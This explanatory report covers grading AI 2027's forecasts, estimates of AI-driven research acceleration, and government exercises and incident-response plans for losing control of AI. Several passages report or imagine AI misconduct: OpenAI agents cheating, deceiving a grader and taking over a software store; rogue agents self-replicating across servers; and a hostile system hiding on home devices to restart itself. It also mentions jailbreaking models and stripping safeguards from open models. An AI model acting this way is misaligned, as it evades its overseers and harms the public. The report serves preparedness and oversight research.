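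METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether agents deceived people. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

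The July investigation shows that outside scrutiny is still far from independent. OpenAI chose the dates, added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their wording.

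The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

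## Scoring a scenario against events

Unlike a warning sign, which is a single event, a scenario with dates contains dozens of claims about a few years, so analysts can start checking it long before its ending is due. *AI 2027* sets its decisive events in 2027, but by early 2026 anyone could compare its chapters on 2025 with what had happened.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare AI 2027, a scenario they co-wrote, with events. They describe four steps: write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are following it and how fast, then adjust the forecast to match. They express the result as a pace, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

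### Turning a story into a pace

Graders start by extracting claims that could turn out to be false. Vague claims are very hard to grade, which is one reason to write specific ones even when, as Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a particular one is unlikely.

Each claim then needs a measure, preferably one that people agree on before they know the result. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but the term could mean many things. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines it precisely enough to test the prediction, and puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

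The simplest way to calculate a pace is to compare dates:

pace = time the scenario allowed / time events took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, six months after publication, so the increase happened at about a third of the scenario's pace (2/6, or 0.33).

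If events haven't reached a predicted value, graders have to estimate how much of the predicted change has happened. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or 19%.

Other claims can't be expressed as a pace. The story puts its leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, a lead that matters a lot to the plot, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the real gap was more like zero to two months.

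### The forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* can now be checked against five years of events. Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. Chip controls came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, and the wave of propaganda he expected did not arrive. AI also first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022, while he had expected that in 2025.

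The essay appeared in August 2021, so AI reached the Diplomacy milestone about three times as fast as predicted, and the chip controls came about two and a half times as fast. The propaganda never arrived, so its pace is zero. The formula averages these to about 1.8, which doesn't describe any of the three.

Alexander was also hardly a neutral judge, as he was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. A stricter test would compare the essay with what other well-informed people expected in 2021, because a forecaster deserves little credit for predicting what everyone else predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo could make this kind of comparison for 2025 because a separate survey had asked forecasters about that year. Like *AI 2027*, those forecasters were too optimistic about coding tests. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated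 the AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two.

### Sixty-five per cent

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that, on the claims they could measure, progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace. They thought most of the other claims were on track. For example, agents appeared but struggled to win widespread use, as the story had predicted.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
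|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, though probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| How much AI speeds up research on AI software | Rising during 2025 | Far behind |

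The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%, because they were mainly uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing power would make AI. Their reason is sensible, but a grader who wanted the scenario to look more accurate could have reported 84% from the same data.

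Errors in the scenario can also affect its score. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published line, which contained a mistake. METR (2026) also changed the measure in January 2026, expanding its set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and revising 53 of them, so the graders had to adjust for the new version.

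The category that scored worst, at 17%, was how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders, replying to a critic at Second Thoughts, said the score mostly reflected a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. For example, a story might begin with AI speeding up research by 20% and predict 50% a year later. If the true figures turn out to be 5% and then 20%, AI's contribution has quadrupled, but the pace is scored as zero because the later figure only matches the story's starting point.

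A pace can also be used to revise a scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so they moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The project later estimated a somewhat faster pace, with a preliminary 75% in July 2026 and 70% to 90% in August.

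### How much does AI speed up research?

The worst-scoring category matters most, because the scenario depends on AI doing AI research. That category is also very hard to measure. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project explained that the starting estimate in *AI 2027* was too high because the scenario came out before that result.

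METR tried again with newer tools, but it cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. In February 2026 METR wrote that AI was probably speeding up developers by then, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

Survey estimates are higher. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents thought AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. Yet the trial that found a slowdown took place around March 2025. Both results could be right, since the two groups differed, but people seem to be poor judges of their own speed.

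Output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the newer code was as good and no wordier, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

AI can make researchers more productive without speeding up progress, and progress can speed up for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to models trained to reason at length. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

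Anthropic was also cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In September it still reported no sustained doubling.

### The reversal of November 2026

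METR's study of Anthropic's private data lasted 11 weeks, until the end of October, and included about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

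The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the change is clear only when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed.

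METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project used these figures to revise its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Roughly, if progress runs at 1.9 times the historical rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone brings the rate to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. They concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

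The new figure covers only one measure, so it doesn't update the 65% score, which combined 15 predictions. That measure had lagged furthest behind the story and was now ahead of it, which was unlikely under the project's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%.

The forecast now centred on a superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but all of the project's forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

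| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |
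| Run the project's full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods agree, but they are less independent than the table suggests because they rely heavily on data from one company. In the last method, the model gave a very low probability to a speed-up this large, so the runs that pass the filter are a small and unusual group. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

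All of these forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The project recommends an industry-wide pause, so if companies followed its advice, nobody could count the forecasts as wrong. Graders would need to agree in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies must take part, to void the forecasts.

### How much rests on one estimate

The five-month lead depends on converting between two measures. The multipliers in *AI 2027* apply only to progress from better algorithms, while the 1.7 applies to all progress, including from more computing power. Comparing the 1.7 directly with the story's multiplier of 1.9 for the end of 2026 would wrongly suggest that events were behind the story.

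Suppose, as in the story, that algorithms normally supply half of all progress and computing power the other half. Algorithms then have to improve 2.4 times as fast for total progress to run at 1.7 times the old rate, because (2.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.7. The story reaches that point around the start of 2027. By this rough method, events are a couple of months ahead of the story, not five.

A different estimate from METR's report would reverse the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 when it varied the analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than others do. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI still accounts for 80% of the gain, algorithms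 are improving only about 1.6 times as fast. The story reaches that rate in the first half or middle of 2026, so events would be several months behind it.

Readers can't settle this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

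METR also acknowledged that the index favours tasks a computer can mark, on which AI may be improving faster than on messier work. On the other hand, it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if the doubling is real. On the same half-and-half assumption, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and her simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so researchers would have to work 3² = 9 times as fast to triple the rate of discovery. Because easy ideas run out sooner at that speed, she guesses that the speed-up is now about 10 times. Anthropic staff estimate their own speed-up at around 12 times, according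 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though this figure comes partly from informal polls.

Given Cotra's calculation, anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up hard to believe has a reason to doubt the doubling, or that AI caused most of it. She takes the doubling seriously and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

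### Forecasters who expect later dates

Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but go too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, and against plans that assume they won't.

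Others remain much further from the scenario's timeline. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In June the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median AGI date of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

Differences in definition don't explain that gap. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures Project's second milestone is an AI better than top experts at virtually everything. The project sees a good chance of reaching the harder milestone two decades before the institute's experts expect the easier one. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's report, so their next answers will show how far it changed their minds.

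Scoring past predictions may not resolve the disagreement between the two sides. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect human-level AI late without expecting slow progress on tests, because they may think test scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at work. Such a person could predict every score correctly and still expect AGI in 2050.

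### What a good score proves about control

The 15 numerical predictions concern tests, money, computing power and research speed. None is about whether people can direct or stop an AI system, so all 15 could come true in a future where AI improves very quickly and people keep control of it.

A good score still raises the chance of the bad ending, because that ending is less likely if AI never becomes as capable as the scenario describes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progresses as fast as in *AI 2027* and, if it does, a 30% chance that people lose control. The chance of both is 6%. If good scores raise the first figure to 60%, the chance of both rises to 18%, although the scoring has produced no evidence about the 30%.

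Lifland and Kokotajlo did look at a few claims about behaviour. *AI 2027* predicted that products in 2025 would no longer cause incidents as extreme as Bing's "Sydney" unless users deliberately prompted them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo weren't sure whether to count this against the scenario, since users had partly encouraged it. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

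The events of July 2026 partly match the story. OpenAI's agents cheated and tried to fool a grader, much as readers of the story would expect. But investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which is a hopeful difference from the story.

Graders could extract more claims about control from the scenario before the outcomes are known. In the story, Chinese spies steal the leading model in February 2027, and by March the best models no longer reason in language people can read. Graders could score the theft as yes or no, though the public might not hear of it for months. For the second claim, testers could measure how often people who read a model's reasoning correctly predict what it does next, and agree now on a cutoff below which the reasoning counts as unreadable.

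## Testing plans with exercises and scenario sets

Scoring *AI 2027* gives a government a rough idea of how fast events are moving, but doesn't show whether its own plans would work. Officials can test a plan by running it through a scenario to find where the plan fails, either on paper or around a table with people playing the main actors.

### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a game in which each player takes a role, such as energy minister or head of an AI company. An organiser describes the situation, the players say what they would order, offer or refuse in their roles, and an umpire decides what happens as a result. After a few turns, the players drop their roles and hold a debrief to discuss what went wrong.

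Suppose that in a tabletop exercise, an AI agent is copying itself across rented servers, and the minister orders a cloud company to shut down one of its regions. The player running the cloud company asks which law gives the minister that power, since hospitals use the same servers. Nobody knows. The umpire rules that the lawyers need 36 hours, and by the next turn the agent has moved abroad. In the debrief, the players agree that the government needs to have the legal power and a list of the hospitals before an emergency. Several officials could have approved a written plan to "shut down affected servers" without thinking of either requirement.

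### RAND's rogue agents

RAND's "Day After" exercises take two hours and need no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one about loss of control. The players act as the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

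In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control that are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are. Notetakers record the questions that hold the players up and the tools they wish they had.

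All four groups struggled to work out who was responsible. If China was behind the attack, the players saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for "no-regret" options that would make sense in either case. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

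The players also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which ones they were or whether the government could shut them down. Some thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because the attackers might control the software. The players wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the US had not done the work needed to write one.

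OpenAI did not recognise the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents until a week after the attack ended, so the players were probably right to worry about identifying the attacker. That attack did far less harm than the one in the game, but if a government had suspected China, it could have spent that week preparing the wrong response.

RAND writes the scenario in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn don't affect the second. The exercise can therefore show what officials would need, but not whether their orders would have worked. Only seven of the 50 players were current or former government principals, and nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, so a real committee might cope better or worse.

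Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 runs of nine AI scenarios in about a year and describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In one of them, China announces a $200 billion project to build human-level AI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that the players' advice depended on how they defined human-level AI, because the definition affected how much time they thought they had. Players who expected the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Officials who haven't agreed on a definition before a crisis could lose hours arguing about it.

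### Games about the race

The AI Futures Project runs its own four-hour game for 8 to 14 players, whose decisions change what happens next. It has run the game more than 30 times, with players including researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. At the start, an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Every game includes cyberattacks, and most end with superintelligence. In some, the governments barely react and leave the leading company in charge.

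Intelligence Rising is an older game, in which teams play countries and companies racing to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies in the games usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams frequently stole each other's models or research secrets. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying it.

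Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Companies rarely cooperated until a government stepped in, and players who had agreed to slow down often deceived each other. Over the years, the three facilitators became more worried about war and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

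These lessons come from a structured interview in which the three facilitators looked back on nearly 200 hours of play. They are useful as the impressions of experienced observers, but they are not a count of what players did. People tend to remember dramatic games best, so the facilitators may have overstated how often the races ended in violence.

### Why the results are not odds

A few of the AI Futures Project's games ended in a third world war, but the share that did isn't a sound estimate of the real chance of such a war, because the games aren't random samples of the real future. The organisers chose to start after China had stolen the model, and games that started a year earlier, or with better security, might produce no wars at all. If 3 games out of 30 ended in war, that would not justify putting the real chance at 10%, or even at between 2% and 27% to allow for the small sample.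 Another 300 games would give a more precise figure only for how often the game ends in war.

Players also know they are in a game, so someone acting as president may gamble in the last half hour because the game is about to end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so a game's outcome may depend heavily on who plays.

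A single game can still expose a gap in a plan. If one player points out that a cloud company could refuse an order, officials can check the law, and it doesn't matter how rarely the point comes up. A surprising game can also give analysts a new scenario to add to their set. A result that turns up in every game is harder to interpret. Theft of AI models is common in Intelligence Rising and built into the AI Futures Project's game, but this may only show that the designers had the same worries.

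### Starting from the failure

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and works backwards to find out why. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan may find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine.

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a major terrorist attack that uses AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, defined such an event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. An escaped agent that did as much damage on its own would not count, because no terrorist would be involved. The paper is still relevant here because it examines how a developer loses control over what people do with a model.

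Casper expects the attack to involve one of two kinds of model. The first is a poorly protected closed model, which users can reach only through its developer. Attackers would trick it into helping with carefully worded requests. The second is an open model that anyone can download. Attackers could use it as it is, retrain it to remove its safeguards for at most a few thousand dollars, or download a version someone else has already altered. Casper said a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 of these altered versions. He also said open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so by around Christmas 2026 one might match the hacking ability that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed earlier in the year.

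For closed models, he recommends that developers remove dangerous research from the training data, train the model to refuse disguised requests, monitor whole conversations for harmful sequences of steps, and restrict users who keep asking about biological hazards. He thinks these safeguards are strong when a developer uses all of them well, though they make the model less useful, because a system that helps with legitimate virology can also help with harmful virology. Developers have far fewer reliable safeguards for open models.

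A government could use two of the UK scenarios to test a plan that relies on companies monitoring their users. The plan might work in Transformation Economy, where a few companies hold the best systems, but it would fail in Open Frontier, where anyone can download a strong system.

Casper thinks that "something's eventually going to happen" and that governments should make disasters rarer and easier to survive. He hopes the pre-mortem will improve the debate after the first attack, so that there isn't a second. Curi (2026) reported in Axios on 9 October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately working through what the public and politicians would do after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

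According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down. They expect a shutdown to be difficult because so much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and people have already downloaded many open models. The planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. OpenAI told Axios that its teams practise a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

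The companies have good reason to prepare, but their exercises probably focus on their own survival as businesses. If a government relied on those exercises, the companies could be the only ones with draft laws ready when the disaster came, even though the laws were meant to restrain them.

### Comparing plans by regret

An exercise tests one plan at a time, but a government usually has to choose between several. Lempert, Popper and Bankes favour robust decision making, which means looking for a plan that does acceptably well in many futures instead of the one that does best in the most likely future.

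One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best available plan would have done. The invented scores below run from 0 to 10, with the regret in brackets. Under "continue", companies develop AI as they do now. Under "staged pauses", they stop at agreed levels of capability until their systems pass safety tests. Under "halt", they train no stronger models.

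| Plan | Plateau | Slow erosion | Takeover attempt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 (0) | 4 (3) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Staged pauses | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |
| Halt | 2 (7) | 5 (2) | 8 (0) | 7 |

If AI progress stalls, continuing is best, because pauses would only delay useful products and halting would give up most of the benefits to avoid a danger that never came. Halting scores only 5 in the slow erosion scenario, because institutions could go on handing work to the AI they already have. Staged pauses are the best plan in only one scenario, but their largest regret is 3, so a planner who wanted to limit the worst regret would choose them.

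That choice depends on the scores. Someone who thinks today's AI already offers most of the benefits might raise halt's plateau score from 2 to 7. Halt would then beat staged pauses, with a largest regret of 2. The two plans tie when the score is 6. The disagreement therefore depends on how much people would lose from a halt if AI turned out to be harmless, which economists can study without predicting a takeover.

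The method also has an odd weakness, which is that adding a losing plan can change which plan wins. Suppose halt keeps its higher score of 7, and someone adds a fourth plan, a ban on AI in government, that scores 1, 10 and 1. The ban's largest regret is 8, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score for slow erosion to 10, which increases halt's largest regret to 5 and leaves that of staged pauses at 3. Staged pauses win again, although neither plan's scores have changed. Planners should therefore check whether their choice changes when they add or remove options.

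Regret also ignores probabilities, so it gives a takeover attempt the same weight at 1% as at 50%. If a planner using the original table gave the plateau an 80% chance and the other scenarios 10% each, continuing would have the highest average score, 7.6 against 6.8 for staged pauses. At 60%, 20% and 20%, staged pauses would score higher, 6.6 against 6.2. The averages also depend on the scale. If a successful takeover is so bad that continuing deserves −100 instead of 0, continuing has the worst average even when the plateau has an 80% chance.

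Staged pauses are also easy to reverse, as Ravetz and colleagues recommend, since a company can resume training next month.

### Planning the emergency response

Even a good plan may not prevent every incident, so governments and companies need to know how they would respond to one. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies had no common way of analysing loss of control, and that companies' safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation. Firewalls and malware scanners might not be enough to contain an AI system, and containment could fail if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues recommend that companies write down their escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

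*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026 by Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the Intelligence Rising facilitators, proposes different responses to accidents and to hostile systems. In an accident, AI systems might set each other off faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a market crash. For these cases the paper recommends circuit breakers, which would stop the harm by automatically cutting the connection between the systems. Similar devices halt stock trading and shut down nuclear reactors. Circuit breakers are easy to reset, and people could install them now with little political difficulty.

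A hostile system would adapt to whatever people did. Responders would have to escalate step by step, with more senior people authorising each step, and keep every measure in place until they had confirmed that it had worked. The paper sorts these measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects at most one data centre, for example by isolating a single system.
- **Class 1** cuts networks or closes whole groups of data centres.
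- **Class 2** shuts down power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Stopping the system is only the first stage. In the paper's example, a hostile system hides pieces of itself on people's home devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the system when the restrictions ease. Responders therefore have to remove the threat before they turn everything back on, and the shutdown keeps doing damage in the meantime.

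The paper suggests using a class of measures when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the measures themselves. Suppose a Class 1 shutdown would cost $50 billion and would certainly prevent an incident that might otherwise cause $1 trillion in damage. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of that damage passes 5%. If hospitals and food suppliers had backups that cut the cost to $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%. Preparing for shutdowns therefore lets officials act earlier, on weaker evidence. The paper adds that preparation might deter a hostile system, because the system would expect people to carry out their threat.

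The paper's main gap is detection, which it leaves for later work. Responders need to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, and a hostile system could try to make its actions look accidental. OpenAI's responders faced a similar problem in early July 2026, when they treated the agents' takeover of the software store as an ordinary security fault. The paper also says little about how countries would coordinate, although a system that had spread abroad would be beyond any one government's reach.

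### A plan written as a scenario

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project also used a scenario to recommend a plan. Its *AI 2040* introduced a long story, *Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the team wants a deal between all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and safely. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said this would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal, in which joint regulation means neither country has to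 worry that the other is cutting corners.

Plan A is the closest of the three plans in the regret table to staged pauses, but life still changes very quickly under it. In a footnote that a reader quoted under the announcement, world output appears to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. People could still lose influence to institutions that no longer needed them in an economy growing that fast, so a planner should test Plan A against a gradual loss of influence as well as takeover.

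Players of Intelligence Rising often deceived each other after agreeing to slow down, so Plan A depends heavily on whether each country can check what the other is doing. To test this, organisers could start a game just after the deal and secretly tell one team to cheat. If the other teams couldn't catch the cheating in time, the plan would need better inspections. A complete halt might make cheating even more tempting, because a small secret project would be worth more if everyone else had stopped.

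The same reader doubted the story's politics because he thought it assumed that by 2028 American leaders would see AI and competition with China as a single problem, while most politicians treat them as separate. He also pointed out that the story left out the possibility that the government might take over the AI companies, which would be a popular and easily understood policy. This is a serious objection by the project's own standard of repeatedly asking what each actor would do next, though governments under public pressure have responded in many other ways.

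### Why rehearsed warnings go unused

In 2017 outgoing officials from the Obama administration ran a pandemic exercise to help train their successors. In 2019 the US health department ran another, Crimson Contagion, about a respiratory virus that began in China and spread around the world. The US was still badly prepared for Covid-19, even though, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted by Mechanical Dolphin, its government had examined a pandemic in depth three times in four years, found likely shortcomings and in some cases recommended specific action.

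Ramírez defines scenarios as a small set of possible future contexts made for someone, for a purpose, "and used". By his definition the pandemic exercises were unfinished, since few of the lessons seem to have reached the people who set budgets. Acting on a warning usually means spending money now for a benefit that may never come. Participants often lack the authority to carry out their recommendations, and they move to other jobs. A later minister may inherit the written findings without having taken part in the exercise and failed.

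Some preparations were also for the wrong event. The UK had assumed an influenza outbreak and, according to the legal scholar Opi Outhwaite, had focused on sending its experts overseas rather than on handling an outbreak at home. Similarly, a government that practised only for the sudden attack in RAND's game could miss a slow loss of control.

Hindsight makes the failure look more obvious than it was. Governments rehearse many disasters that never happen and can't afford to act on every recommendation. That is a good reason to start with measures that would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, such as backups for water and power.

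Exercises on AI face the same problem. Smith and colleagues think US policy will probably develop in response to crises, so their findings may not be acted on until one happens. The executives in Curi's report are also waiting for a crisis. Meanwhile, an agency can give each finding a named owner and a deadline, then run the same exercise a year later with new players. RAND's players wanted to know which machines the government could shut down and how to reach the companies that run them. If the new players still can't find out, the owner of that finding should have to explain why.
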